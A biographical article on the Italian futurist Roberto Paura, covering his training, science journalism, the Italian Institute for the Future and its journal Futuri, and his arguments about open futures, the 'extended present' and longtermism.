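# Roberto Paura: Italian science journalist, futurist and president of the Italian Institute for the Future

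## Who is Roberto Paura, and how did he come to study the future?

Roberto Paura (born 1986) is an Italian science and cultural journalist who helped bring futures studies back into Italian public debate. Futures studies is the interdisciplinary study of possible, probable and preferable futures, and of how people imagine and act on them. In 2013 Paura founded the Italian Institute for the Future (IIF), a non-profit in Naples. Edgeryders' *Italian Institute for the Future* describes it as the country's first centre for futures studies. Paura edits the institute's journal, *Futuri*, and writes books for general readers. People in the field often call themselves futurists, a term unrelated here to the Italian art movement of the early twentieth century.

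He matters to the Italian debate mainly as an advocate and explainer. Few people in Italy were working on futures studies when he took it up, and much of his public work has tried to persuade non-specialists that the long term deserves organised thought. At Scienza e Virgola, a festival in Trieste, he and the biologist Danilo Zagaria discussed why people today find it hard to think about tomorrow. *Roberto Paura a Trieste*, a press item on the website of the city's International School for Advanced Studies (SISSA), headlines his warning that the big technology companies may colonise the future. It introduces him as a *divulgatore scientifico*, a populariser of science, which fairly describes his background.

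### Education

In *All possible futures* (2023), an interview on the website of the Italian lighting manufacturer iGuzzini, the interviewer credits Paura with studies in international relations and nuclear physics. Paura replies that he is neither a political scientist nor a physicist, and that he is completing a degree in history without being a historian. Neither of his short biographical notes, from 2017 and 2025, names the university or the year of his international relations degree, and the later one leaves out his education altogether.

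Paura studied how people explain physics to the public for his doctorate at the University of Perugia, in a joint programme in physics and geology. He had a grant from Italy's National Institute for Nuclear Physics (INFN). The university's *PhD students topics* lists him in the physics curriculum, with Lubrano as his tutor, and gives his topic in English as "Science Outreach - The popularization of contemporary theoretical physics". The interviewer's phrase "nuclear physics" probably comes from the funder's name. Valentina Mariani, who held an INFN grant in the same intake, did research closer to what a reader would expect from that phrase. She worked on double parton scattering, in which two separate pairs of quarks or gluons interact within a single particle collision.

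The physics doctoral programme in Perugia evidently treated public communication as a proper subject of research, and Paura was not unusual there. Pamela Pergolini, who was in the same intake and had the same tutor, studied what physics masterclasses do for students' scientific literacy. Lisa Halfon, a year behind them, had an INFN grant for a project on citizen science.

The dates of Paura's doctorate are less certain than its topic. He belonged to the thirty-first of Italy's numbered doctoral intakes. The University of Perugia's *PhD Project presentations* (2015) shows the thirtieth intake presenting its projects on 13 February 2015, so he probably began about a year after that group. In 2017 the Stazione Zoologica Anton Dohrn, a marine biology institute in Naples, still described him in a speaker's note as a doctoral student. The university now lists him among its alumni. An Italian doctorate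 normally takes three years, which suggests he finished in late 2018 or in 2019, but this is an estimate because the list gives no defence date. It also gives only the topic of his thesis, not the formal title.

On this dating, Paura had already been running his institute for at least two years when he started the doctorate, so physics cannot have led him to study the future. The doctorate extended the work he already did for a living, explaining science to non-scientists.

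### Journalism and science communication

According to a 2017 speaker's note, Paura had worked for Città della Scienza, the science centre in Naples, and as a science journalist for various publications. He had also begun to write about science journalism itself. His article "Il giornalismo scientifico corre sul filo" (roughly "Science journalism on the tightrope") appeared in July 2014 in issue 29 of *micron*, the magazine of Umbria's environmental protection agency, Arpa Umbria.

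His later outlets focus more on culture and science fiction. The biographical note in Darconza and Gianotti's *ExtramondiNoir* (2025), a volume of essays from Urbino University Press, lists *Delos Science Fiction*, *Il Tascabile* and *L'Indiscreto*, and describes him as deputy editor of *Quaderni d'Altri Tempi*. For *Quaderni*, he wrote *Domande fondamentali in cerca di risposte* ("Fundamental questions in search of answers"), a review of two popular books on theoretical physics, one by Giovanni Amelino-Camelia and one by Frank Close. The review falls within the topic of his doctorate and opens with Albert Einstein writing to the mathematician Felix Klein in 1917 about the future of physics.

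Paura also edited Megaverso, a series of popular science books published by Cento Autori. The name may be a joke for science fiction readers, since in lecture slides from 2016 he uses "Megaverso" for the shared virtual world that Neal Stephenson called the Metaverse in his novel *Snow Crash* (1992). But some physicists have used "megaverse" for a multitude of universes, and the series could just as easily have taken its name from them.

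Most of his essays combine science fiction and physics. Author Wars' online *Roberto Paura Bibliography* lists a profile of Isaac Asimov, a survey of Asimov's aliens, a piece on *Dune*, three instalments on the "discovery" of the multiverse, and an essay on whether the film *Tenet* gets the physics of reversing time right. Other titles deal with cryonic preservation, artificial intelligence and global megatrends. Only one of the twenty or so entries has a date, so the list shows his range but is poor evidence of when his interests changed. He has continued to combine the two subjects. *ExtramondiNoir* includes a chapter he wrote with Daniele Puleio, a teacher of religion, on the television series *Devs*, in which a company builds a quantum computer powerful enough to reconstruct the past. The chapter covers topics from superdeterminism, the idea that even an experimenter's choice of what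 to measure follows from earlier causes, to simulated paradises.

Paura's *Scienza, fantascienza e storytelling* (2016) shows most clearly how he taught all this. It is the slides of a lecture he gave on 16 November 2016 at Suor Orsola Benincasa, a university in Naples. According to the subtitle, the lecture would explain why students of communication and digital culture need to know *Star Wars* and *Seven Brief Lessons on Physics*, the bestseller by the physicist Carlo Rovelli.

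The lecture began with the scientists who advise film and television makers. For *Interstellar*, the physicist Kip Thorne and a group of students covered the blackboards with equations for an imagined physics of the future, based on present theories of quantum gravity. Thorne had proposed two rules for the film. Nothing in it could break a firmly established law of physics, and any speculation about less understood laws had to start from ideas that at least some respectable scientists would entertain. Paura's other cases suggest that the scientists benefit too. David Saltzberg, the scientific adviser to *The Big Bang Theory*, found that working with professional storytellers had improved his public speaking.

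Paura then turned to technique. In 1970 the astronaut Jack Swigert reported from Apollo 13 that the crew had "had a problem". The 1995 film changed the line to the present tense and cut a word or two, which made it quicker and more urgent without changing the facts. Paura's point was that scientists tend to link their facts with "and", but would hold an audience better with "and, but, therefore", which presents a situation, then a conflict, then the search for a way out. The advice is practical, but it has a drawback that isn't covered in the slides. Plenty of good science contains no conflict, and a writer who needs one may be tempted to invent it.

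In the last part of the lecture, Paura turned from science to the future and set novels and films beside the events of their time. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* appeared in 1968, the same year as John Brunner's novel of overpopulation, *Stand on Zanzibar*. William Gibson's *Neuromancer* introduced readers to cyberspace in 1984, a year after the network that preceded the internet adopted its modern protocol. These pairings show that writers and scientists worried about the same things at the same time, but not that either group influenced the other. On one slide, Paura does claim influence, saying that the television film *The Day After* impressed Ronald Reagan so strongly that he abandoned the doctrine of mutual assured destruction for strategic defence. The dates contradict this, because Reagan announced the defence programme in March 1983 and the film aired that November.

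Paura treated *Star Wars* itself differently, as a reflection of the present. He quoted a newspaper article that traces George Lucas's plots of corruption and power to Vietnam and Watergate, then describes how the saga entered the political vocabulary of Reagan's America. He also quoted Gibson as saying that a science fiction writer's job is to generate scenarios, not to predict what will happen. Futures studies makes a similar distinction.

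### From journalism to futures studies

Paura told iGuzzini that he was drawn to the field partly because he likes the places where disciplines meet, avoids specialising too far, and tends to ask where present trends will lead if nobody manages them. Through his science reporting he also met experts from many fields, and through them he came to see the future as an urgent topic that hardly anyone studied. He then discovered futures studies through the very few Italians practising it at the start of the 2010s, and decided to try to relaunch it. He was looking back over ten years, and people often simplify their own histories, but the order of events supports his account.

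Paura objects to the word "futurology", which the interviewer uses for the field, and one of his essays is titled "Non chiamatela futurologia" ("Don't call it futurology"). He says futurology deals only with probable futures because it rests on the naive assumption that a foreseeable future already exists. About fifty years ago, futures studies widened its scope to include possible and preferable futures, and how all three kinds depend on one another.

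If young people are leaving a hill town, its probable future can be estimated by extending the population figures, which might give half the inhabitants and no school by 2050. Its possible futures also include less likely events, such as an influx of remote workers or a landslide that closes the only road. Its preferable future is the one the residents would choose, perhaps a smaller town that keeps its school and clinic. Residents may disagree about which future they prefer, and that disagreement can't be resolved with statistics.

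The tools for studying probable futures are mostly quantitative. Analysts study past trends in a set of figures, or combine several measures into a predictive index. When there isn't enough data, researchers can use a Delphi survey, which Paura describes as part quantitative and part qualitative. The organisers choose a group of experts and ask how likely certain events are and how much each would matter. In the classic form, the experts answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of the group's replies, and then revise their answers over further rounds. The anonymity keeps a famous or forceful member from swaying the rest. The result is still opinion, and a badly chosen panel can be confidently wrong.

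In horizon scanning, researchers study sources such as reports, journals and news instead of consulting people. They follow megatrends, which are slow, large-scale changes, such as population ageing, that shape many areas of life over decades. They also look for emerging phenomena and for "wild cards", unlikely events with heavy consequences. Paura treats wild cards and "black swans" as the same thing. Strictly, a black swan is an event that almost nobody had thought of beforehand, so scanning cannot guarantee finding one.

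Scenario building comes last and draws on the rest. A scenario is a coherent account of how some future could come about, and the method depends on whether researchers want only the most probable course of events or several possible ones. As an example of the same way of thinking, Paura points to the scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations climate body, which combine economic and political paths with changes in the environment. He traces the origin of futures studies to the Club of Rome, the international group behind the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*. That is a late starting point, since researchers at the RAND Corporation in California had devised the Delphi survey in the 1950s, but it explains why he places the environment so near the centre of the field.

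Researchers can also build a scenario around a preferable future and use it to decide what to do now. The hill town would start from the school it wants in 2050 and work back, through the families it would need and the houses and jobs that might keep them there, to what the council should put in next year's budget. Practitioners call this kind of work foresight when an organisation or government uses it to prepare for several possible futures.

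## What are the Italian Institute for the Future and the networks around it?

Organised futures research in Italy began decades before Paura founded his institute in 2013. *Futuribili*, a journal of futures research and social forecasting, first appeared in 1967 and stopped in 1974. It returned in 1994, after sociologists in Gorizia and Trieste had held conferences and summer schools with the Moscow forecaster Igor Bestuzhev-Lada. In Rome, Eleonora Barbieri Masini taught futures studies at the Pontifical Gregorian University and founded the Italian branch of The Millennium Project, an international network of futurists. Roberto Poli teaches social forecasting at the University of Trento and directs a master's course in the subject. The course had reached its eleventh edition by the time of Poli's *CV breve*, from 2024 or later, so if it has run every year, it started within about two years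 of Paura's institute.

Italian futures research therefore did not begin with the institute, although the institute is described on Edgeryders as Italy's first centre for futures studies. It may have been the first independent body in Italy to devote itself wholly to the subject and address the general public.

The field's main weakness was its small audience. In a conference report edited by the futures researcher Di Berardo (2019), the journalist Massimiliano Andreozzi complained that Italian media, economics faculties and management schools showed polite interest in futures studies but rarely changed what they taught. That was six years after Paura started, so the audience in 2013 was probably even smaller.

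### The institute's work

The institute's first stated aim is to improve public debate about coming challenges and the long-term strategies they require. It also runs what it calls research observatories, builds scenarios, and organises talks and workshops.

Its best-documented research group is the Center for European Futures, a forum for debate about the future of Europe and the European Union. The Italian Institute for the Future lists Adriano Cozzolino, Giulia Cimini, Valerio Alfonso Bruno and Maria Francesca De Tullio as the centre's team, which does not include Paura. The centre started a series of research papers just over a year after it was created, and in 2023 it called for articles for its third annual special issue of *Futuri* on Europe. In one of its proposals, on EU cultural policy, the centre looked to the commons (places and resources that communities run together) as a remedy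 for the precarious state of cultural work after the pandemic closures.

The institute produced a guide to global megatrends for general readers, *Guida ai megatrend globali*, which covers twenty trends and how they affect one another. Its teaching uses similar material. It taught the session on inequality in a Catania course on futures and sustainability. Inequality between countries has fallen and fewer people live in extreme poverty, but the gap between the richest and poorest parts of the population has grown.

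The institute offers more specialised training through the School of Quantitative Methods for Foresight, which it runs with The Millennium Project's Italian branch. The Millennium Project announced the school's third edition for 26–30 November 2024 in Sasso Marconi, near Bologna, with two modules, the first introductory. In September 2024 the same partners offered a masterclass on causal layered analysis, a method for examining the worldviews and myths that underlie the usual account of a problem. Sohail Inayatullah, who devised the method, taught the class with Ivana Milojević.

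Some of the institute's projects have little to do with forecasting. In 2019 it worked with the European Movement Albania on T.A.K.E. PART, a project funded by the EU's Erasmus+ programme. The partners produced a handbook on the digital skills young people need to take part in public life.

### *Futuri*

The institute, a small non-profit, publishes the journal *Futuri* twice a year. The June 2025 issue was number 23 and came in the journal's twelfth year, which puts the first issue in 2014 and means the journal has kept almost exactly to its schedule. Paura edits the journal and writes its editorials, and the sociologist Riccardo Campa coordinates a scientific committee of about two dozen people.

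Paura also contributes articles. In issue 9 (2017), he wrote with Carmen Papaleo and Daniela Porpiglia about how algorithms, platforms and blockchain might change finance. In issue 20 (2023), he, Di Berardo and Carolina Facioni surveyed futures studies in Italy.

The journal has changed over the years. Issue 9 began with short pieces on topics such as self-driving cars and personalised medicine, followed by articles on the quality of life in 2030 and longer scenarios, and ended with a work of fiction, Nino Martino's "Pianeta d'erba" ("Planet of grass"). Issue 23 had no fiction and ran to about 400 pages, which the editors divided into trends, theories, practices and scenarios.

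*Futuri* publishes work in several forms, in Italian and English. *NATO looking up* (Chabert, 2023) is a conventional academic article about the alliance's reliance on satellites and the Russian and Chinese weapons that could disable them. In *Robotica umanità*, Minervini interviewed the Neapolitan roboticist Bruno Siciliano about exoskeletons, artificial hands and robots shaped like animals. Asked which future was most frightening, Siciliano chose one in which people could no longer tell machines from humans, though he admitted that it also fascinated him.

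The Millennium Project's *Italian publication of WFD 2022 results on Futuri* (2024) calls *Futuri* a scientific journal. The committee and the format of many articles support the label, but the contributors and their subjects vary enough that readers have to judge each article separately. Contributors to issue 23 included professors, doctoral students, an architect, a health-service manager and several consultants. In that issue, Facioni, who works at Italy's national statistics office, argued that futures studies belongs within science, and Rossella Fava considered whether human beings can influence reality through quantum effects in the brain.

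### The Naples conferences

Many of those articles begin as conference talks. On 26 May 2017, the institute held a meeting called "Vivere (bene) nel 2030" ("Living (well) in 2030") at the National Library in Naples, with help from an Italian association for research on the quality of life. In *Una road-map per il 2030*, the editorial of issue 9, Paura presented the papers as material for Italy's sustainable development strategy.

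The later conferences are larger and take place every September. The 2023 edition, "Futuri (im)possibili" ("(Im)possible futures"), ran from 28 to 30 September. According to The Millennium Project, the title alluded to people's growing difficulty in imagining a different future. *Futuri* collected the main papers in its July 2024 issue. The next conference, "Osare il futuro" ("Daring the future"), opened on 26 September 2024 with the masterclass on causal layered analysis and supplied much of issue 23.

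For 2025 the institute chose "Closed Future / Open Futures". In the call for papers, the organisers argued that the old belief in a single future had returned because enthusiasm for machine learning had revived deterministic thinking in the sciences, including the social sciences, and because politicians and technologists were again telling the public that there was no alternative. Suggested topics included expansion into space as destiny and "future-washing", the use of talk about the future as public relations.

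The Millennium Project's *Futures Studies Conference 2025 in Italy* (2025) announced more than one hundred speakers across 18 panels and 4 workshops for the conference, which ran from 25 to 27 September. The futurist Wendy Schultz was to give the opening lecture, on chaos, complexity and leadership. The institute invited women futurists to present their own work in the opening session, along with the life of an earlier woman in the field. It waived their conference fee and planned a volume of these biographies for 2026.

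A hundred speakers is a large number for this field in Italy. A national meeting of futurists in Rome in 2019 had 101 registered participants, including speakers. But the number of speakers is a better measure of the community's size than of the papers' quality. Proposals were limited to 2,000 characters and due on 15 July, and the organisers promised decisions by the end of the month, which left them about two weeks to read everything. It is unclear whether the institute held another edition in 2026.

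### The Association of Italian Futurists

A separate body, the Association of Italian Futurists (AFI), organised the 2019 meeting in Rome. iGuzzini credits Paura with founding AFI, but Di Berardo records that he was one of thirteen people who founded it on 15 December 2018. Poli became president and Paura treasurer. The group had grown out of two earlier meetings, in Trento in April 2017 and in Bologna a year later.

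AFI has a narrower purpose than the institute. It wants Italy to recognise futurists as a profession, and its founders planned a register of practitioners with rules for admission and training, and a code of conduct. They also had to persuade organisations that the job was worth paying for. Paura, Poli and Di Berardo did most of the work of selecting proposals for the Rome meeting, and the institute was a supporting partner.

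The short CV *Roberto Poli* (2022) and the later CV both still list Poli as AFI's president. A conference notice from the Associazione Futuristi Italiani (2024) gives an address in Trento, where Poli teaches. AFI is therefore separate from the Naples institute, and Paura's affiliation with it is personal. It is unclear whether he is still its treasurer.

The two organisations nonetheless share people. Poli and Di Berardo, both founders of AFI, sit on the scientific committee of *Futuri*. In a field this small, the same few specialists tend to organise the conferences, edit the papers and review one another's books. That helped them build institutions quickly, but it also means that praise within the network is not independent evidence of quality.

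### Other partners

The Millennium Project began in Washington in 1996 and works through national branches called nodes. In *Italy Node Activity Report 2025*, Di Berardo and Di Zio (2025) name themselves as co-chairs of the Italy Node and do not list Paura among its other members. The institute holds the affiliation and is the node's partner in the Naples conferences and the school near Bologna.

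Paura has still worked with the node. He and Di Berardo edited the Italian version of *State of the Future 19.1*, the network's report on global challenges, which the institute published in 2018. The report draws on the opinions of more than 4,500 specialists. In March 2024 Paura chaired a round table in Naples on futures studies and statistics, organised by Simone Di Zio, a statistician and the node's other co-chair. Di Berardo translated the next edition, *State of the Future 20.0*, which the institute and the node published together in November 2025.

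The institute is a member of ASviS, the Italian Alliance for Sustainable Development, which brings together hundreds of organisations that promote the United Nations' development goals for 2030. In May 2025 ASviS launched Ecosistema Futuro ("Future Ecosystem"), a partnership meant to give the future a larger place in Italian politics and culture. *Una governance anticipante per l'Italia* (Di Donato and Miggiano, 2025), the partnership's first paper, is about anticipatory governance, the practice of building long-term thinking into government decisions. It thanks both Paura and Poli for their comments. The acknowledgement shows that people in this policy debate consult Paura personally, but not that he holds a post in the partnership.

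The Institute for Economics and Forecasting in Kyiv lists a memorandum of understanding with the Italian Institute for the Future on mutual assistance in research and education. It dates from April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The connection probably came through Oleksandr Sharov, an economist at the Kyiv institute and former deputy governor of Ukraine's central bank, who sits on the scientific committee of the journal *Futuri* and writes for it. In issue 23, he considered how globalisation might have developed without the First World War.

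The institute is also linked to the World Futures Studies Federation, the field's main international association, through Jennifer Gidley, a former president of the federation and another member of the journal's committee. It is unclear whether Paura or the institute belongs to the federation.

### The foundation and Paura's present roles

By September 2025 the institute had become a foundation, or at least gained one as a sister body. The Millennium Project described the Italian Institute for the Future Foundation as "newly formed", and the programme for the last day of the Naples conference included a workshop where participants would help design its future. Di Berardo was to propose a method for the discussion.

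The programme of the 2026 Futures4Europe conference lists Arianna Mereu under the foundation, with a talk on building fictional characters from possible futures. Mereu, who teaches foresight to fashion students, had already published on this approach in *Futuri* with the Brazilian futurist Joice Preira. Another version of the programme lists Olivia Levrini under both the University of Bologna and the foundation. Levrini was already on *Futuri*'s scientific committee, so the foundation evidently drew on people who had worked with the institute before.

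The change could affect who controls the institute. Under Italian law, the members of an association elect the people who run it. A foundation is an endowment for a stated purpose, and its statute specifies who appoints the board. It is unclear who chairs the new foundation or what became of the original association. The association may have converted itself into the foundation, which Italian law allows, or the founders may have set up the foundation as a separate body.

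This leaves some doubt about Paura's own title. *Roberto Paura*, a 2017 speaker's note, dates his presidency of the institute to 2013, and the report on the Rome meeting still called him president in 2019. His editorship of *Futuri* is easier to confirm, since he was its editor in June 2025, three months before the foundation's workshop in Naples.

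## What do his books and editorials argue about the future?

In his books and in the editorials of *Futuri*, Paura repeatedly argues that people have come to see the future as fixed or as a continuation of the present. He says futures studies should help them imagine other futures and choose among them.

### His main books

- *Occupare il futuro* ("Occupying the future"), Codice Edizioni, 2022. This is his main book on futures studies. Codice Edizioni's *Saggistica 2003* (2023), the publisher's non-fiction catalogue, lists it under sociology at 368 pages and calls it a manifesto.
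- *La fisica del tempo perduto* ("The physics of lost time"), Cento Autori, year unconfirmed. iGuzzini presents it as a popular introduction to futures studies, but the title, a play on Marcel Proust's novel, suggests a book about physics.
- *Antropocene*, Italian Institute for the Future, 2018. Paura and Verso (2018), in *Antropocene. L'umanità come forza geologica*, put together a 262-page anthology that the institute advertised as the first Italian volume on climate fiction. Francesco Verso is a science fiction writer.
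- *XXI secolo. Opere scelte* ("Twenty-first century: selected works"), Italian Institute for the Future, on sale by June 2025. Paura and Gennaro Fucile edited these twenty essays on works of this century that they expect to last, from David Mitchell's novel *Cloud Atlas* to the video game *Elden Ring*.

It is unclear exactly which books he has published on history, the subject of the degree he was finishing in 2023.

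### *Occupare il futuro*

In *Occupare il futuro*, Paura (2022) asks whether a science could know future events the way historians try to know past ones. The best-known science of this kind is "psychohistory", which fictional mathematicians practise in the *Foundation* stories that Isaac Asimov began publishing in 1942. They can't say what any one person will do, but they forecast the behaviour of whole populations, much as a physicist can calculate the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Asimov added the condition that the population must not know the forecast, because people who knew it might act differently.

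According to Paura, the dream of such a science influenced economists, political scientists, strategists and cyberneticians. The economist Paul Krugman has said that psychohistory drew him to economics. Cybernetics is the study of how machines, organisms and organisations steer themselves by feedback, as a thermostat does. If societies also run on feedback, a good enough model might show where a society is heading and how to correct its course. In this spirit, *The Limits to Growth* used a computer to calculate how population, industry, food, resources and pollution would affect one another up to 2100.

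Paura sees two obstacles to a science of the future: societies are complex, so small causes can have large and unexpected effects, and the future is not predetermined. He had already separated these two ideas in *Sperare o aspirare?* ("To hope or to aspire?"), a 2020 article on theology and futures studies. Aristotle's example of tomorrow's sea battle shows the difference. Better data would help if it is already settled whether the fleets will fight and people merely lack the information, but not if nothing is settled until the admirals decide, because then there is no fact yet to know. Paura sides with Bertrand de Jouvenel, a French founder of the field, who distinguished *facta*, things that have happened and can be known, from *futura*, which don't yet exist.

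In the same article, Paura credits the science of complex systems with strengthening belief in an open future. The link is weaker than he suggests, because a system can be impossible to predict and still be fully determined. The equations of a weather model, for example, always give the same result from the same starting point, but a slight error in that starting point soon makes the forecast wrong. Complexity therefore can't prove that the future is open, but Paura doesn't really need it to. Even in a determined world, people's decisions are among the causes of what happens next, so a forecast that leaves them out will often fail.

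The book's proposal builds on the theology in the article. Paura takes a contrast between two Latin words for the future from the German theologian Jürgen Moltmann. *Futurum* is what will grow out of the present, and forecasters study it by extending trends. *Adventus* is a future that people await, and awaiting it changes what they do now. He argues that futures studies has moved from *futurum* towards *adventus* as its practitioners replaced "prediction" with "anticipation", which includes the hopes of different social groups.

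In *Occupare il futuro*, Paura wants to keep the forecasters' tools but use them to imagine new possible futures. By "occupying" the future he means recovering the capacity to aspire to a tomorrow radically different from today. His wording is close to that of the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai, who argued that this capacity is unequally shared because richer people get more practice at making plans and seeing them work. If Appadurai is right, poorer people need practice at planning as well as encouragement.

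Paura asks people to learn where present trends lead, decide what they want instead, and act on it. He told iGuzzini that his institute tries to increase the "capacity for the future" of citizens, young people, businesses and institutions, so that they can shape the future to their own goals, or at least soften its harm, rather than endure it. Suppose a city's planners forecast a third more cars by 2040 and widen the roads to fit them. The wider roads attract more drivers, and the forecast comes true partly because the planners acted on it. Residents who wanted to occupy the future would first decide what kind of city they want, then use the forecast only to see how far present trends are from that goal.

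The verb recalls the Occupy protests of 2011, though it is unclear whether Paura intended this. It also fits his complaint that big technology companies are colonising the future.

### The extended present

Paura wants people to escape what he calls the "extended present" (*presente esteso*), a culture in which people can picture the future only as a continuation of today. He probably didn't invent the phrase, since he put it in quotation marks in 2022 and the sociologist Helga Nowotny had written about an extended present in the late 1980s.

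In *Visioni del post-umano tra arte, scienza e hi-tech* (2022), a review of an exhibition in Bologna, Paura began with the Dutch sociologist Fred Polak, who argued in *The Image of the Future* that a society that stops imagining the future also loses it. Paura argued that the amount of science fiction on streaming services does not contradict Polak, because many series copy present-day Earth with a few variations. He preferred work like that of the Japanese artist Etsuko Yakushimaru, who converted a song into genetic code and inserted it into the DNA of a bacterium. The bacterium could go on copying the song after humanity had disappeared, and some later civilisation might find it.

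The review says little about the cause of this condition, but Paura had considered one a year earlier in *L'egemonia della tecnica e la speranza della magia* ("The hegemony of Technic and the hope of Magic", 2021), an essay on the philosopher Federico Campagna's book *Magia e tecnica*. The essay appeared twenty years after the protests at the G8 summit in Genoa, where demonstrators used the slogan "another world is possible". Paura recalls that the opposite slogan, "there is no alternative", won.

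Campagna uses "Technic" for a way of understanding reality in which everything matters only as a means to something else. A waterfall is a source of energy, a tree is timber, and people are the work they do. In this view, anything that can't be measured has no meaning. The purpose of production is more production, which has no natural end because another item can always be added to a series. Paura is most interested in how Technic has come to look like the only possible system. People who think this way can imagine a future with more of everything, but not one that works by different rules. This is the same idea as the "extended present", though Paura doesn't use that phrase in this essay.

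Campagna's alternative, which he calls "Magic", starts from whatever in a person or thing escapes language and measurement. Paura accepts that it won't start a cultural revolution or replace Technic as the dominant system, but says it can help people heal and live more authentically. Consolation for individuals is an odd basis for a manifesto about changing the future together. Campagna also follows David Hume in treating causality as a way people explain correlations rather than a basic feature of reality. Paura reports this without objection, though anyone who builds a scenario has to explain why one event would lead to another. He can accept Campagna's diagnosis without the metaphysics, and in his later writing on the future he mostly does.

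Paura had pointed to a more ordinary cause in *Intellettuali, elitari, disagiati e contenti*, his 2017 review of Raffaele Alberto Ventura's book about educated young people competing for too few jobs in culture. He wrote that these young people could no longer sustain long collective projects, because they craved immediate satisfaction and had no time to build something that might succeed in two or three years. If insecure work keeps people from thinking far ahead, training in foresight won't be enough to change that.

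### The warning to futurists

Paura applied the argument to his own field in "Osare, e non usare, il futuro" ("Dare the future, don't use it"), his June 2025 editorial in issue 23 of *Futuri*. He begins by welcoming efforts to make the futurist's profession respectable, which he had worked for himself as a founder of the professional association AFI. He wants futurists to stop being gurus with prophecies and instead use rigorous methods to make conjectures about possible futures. That would also make the field more democratic, since anyone can learn a method.

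Paura worries that futurists who want to be useful immediately will treat the future as another resource for present needs. He dates this change to the 1980s, when futures studies began to mix with business management. Earlier futurists had mostly asked large questions about the world and society. *The Limits to Growth* looked more than a century ahead, whereas studies now rarely look beyond ten years. Paura thinks that is about as far ahead as a company answerable to its shareholders can consider. He describes its managers as taming the future, because they want to avoid large surprises and so project the present across those ten years and call the result the future.

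Paura draws support from Raffaello Franchini, an Italian philosopher and pupil of Benedetto Croce, whose *Teoria della previsione* ("Theory of forecasting") appeared in 1964. Franchini wrote that a group in power is interested only in keeping its power, not in foreseeing the future. He contrasted this with a science of the new and the exceptional, for people who must act in a situation that is still unfolding. Paura sees this as an early version of anticipation, and asks futurists to return to their original social mission and question the "extended present".

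The warning about short horizons is persuasive, because a consultant whose client thinks in five-year plans has little reason to ask about 2100. But the history is more complicated. The RAND Corporation, which Paura himself counts among the field's pioneers, did much of its early work for the United States Air Force, so futurists were serving powerful clients long before the 1980s. Paura dates Polak's book about lost images of the future to the early 1970s, when an abridged English edition came out, but the Dutch original appeared in 1955. Some forecasters also still look far ahead, and many of the climate scenarios that Paura admires run to 2100.

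Paura's institute faces the same pressure. Its call for papers in that issue invited talks on foresight in business and on "future-washing". Paura accepts that futurists do practical work, but asks them to keep it from becoming the whole field.

### Can one discipline both forecast and advocate?

Paura thinks forecasting and campaigning for a particular future belong together, since he treats probable and preferable futures as parts of one subject. He makes the point more bluntly in the title of an essay on the astronomer Martin Rees, *Interpretare il futuro? Non basta, va trasformato* ("Interpret the future? It's not enough, it must be transformed").

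There is a good case for futurists giving advice as well as forecasts. Doctors recommend a treatment along with a prognosis, and people don't trust the prognosis less because of it. Forecasters of society can't avoid influencing what they predict anyway, since people react to what they publish, as Asimov saw. A futurist who claims to be neutral may be accepting the client's goals without saying so, which is close to Paura's complaint about the tamed future.

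But doctors can check their prognoses against thousands of earlier patients, and futurists rarely have anything comparable. Forecasters can be scored when they give an event a probability and a date. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80 per cent forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a lower average over many forecasts is better. Nobody can score a preferable future this way. Paura's 2025 editorial and his essays on Campagna and the Bologna exhibition contain no forecasts with a probability and a date, so they have to be judged as arguments.

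Advocates also have a motive to exaggerate, because a frightening forecast may move people to act. If the disaster never comes, they can say the warning worked. Sometimes that is true, but it can be hard for outsiders to tell a successful warning from a bad forecast.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change handles the problem more cautiously than Paura. It sets out what would probably follow from different levels of emissions, and describes its work as relevant to policy but not prescriptive. Paura wants futurists to go further and help people pursue the future they prefer. Futurists could do this without misleading anyone if they published their estimates separately from their recommendations and said whose preferences they had adopted.

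Published criticism of Paura's position is scarce. Independent reviews of *Occupare il futuro* are hard to find, and it is unclear how other futurists have responded to the editorial.

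## What does he think of existential risk, longtermism and AI?

Paura takes existential risks seriously but distrusts many of the people who talk about them, above all technology billionaires. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent collapse of civilisation's prospects. He has written about these risks and AI mostly in long book reviews for *Quaderni d'Altri Tempi*.

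### Capitalism and dangerous technology

In September 2019, Paura reviewed three books on the future together. Most of the dangers he discussed came from the astronomer Martin Rees, including bioterrorism, a superintelligent AI that ends human life, and experiments that run out of control. Rees wants firm regulation and a revised precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back when they can't rule out serious harm. Without these, he expects something like a second Manhattan Project, with scientists again creating a permanent threat to humanity.

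The historians Christophe Bonneuil and Jean-Baptiste Fressoz address why warnings fail. They blame the damage less on ignorance than on a long effort to contain scientific alarms and social protest, since the computing pioneer Charles Babbage had already noted in 1832 that steam engines constantly gave off huge amounts of carbonic acid and other harmful gases.

The third author, Peter Frase, asks who will benefit if machines do most of the work while the climate deteriorates. He sketches four outcomes. Equality leads to communism if resources are abundant and to socialism if they are scarce. Hierarchy with abundance leads to "rentism", in which the owners of patents and copyrights charge everyone else for goods that machines could make at almost no cost. Hierarchy with scarcity leads to "exterminism", in which the rich, who no longer need anyone else's labour, retreat to safe enclaves and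 leave the rest to die out.

Paura concluded that "turbocapitalism" was the real cause of technology's existential risks, as well as of environmental destruction, growing inequality and a weaker global ethics. He says this in his closing lines and barely argues for it. The explanation fits AI, which competing companies are developing, better than it fits older dangers. Governments built the first nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union, which had abolished capitalism, built tens of thousands of them and ran a vast secret biological weapons programme. Rivalry between companies or between states may be the more general cause.

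### The attack on longtermist priorities

In April 2023 Paura reviewed Fabio Chiusi's critical book on Elon Musk. His review, *Il problema con Elon Musk e con il lungotermismo* ("The problem with Elon Musk and with longtermism"), argued that Musk's ideas were infecting the whole discussion of the future. Musk had once seemed a pleasant change from executives who made fortunes from phones and social networks. Paura now thought Musk cared less about the future than about imposing one version of it, through money, technology and social media, and perhaps soon through active politics. Musk spent part of 2025 leading a cost-cutting effort for the Trump administration.

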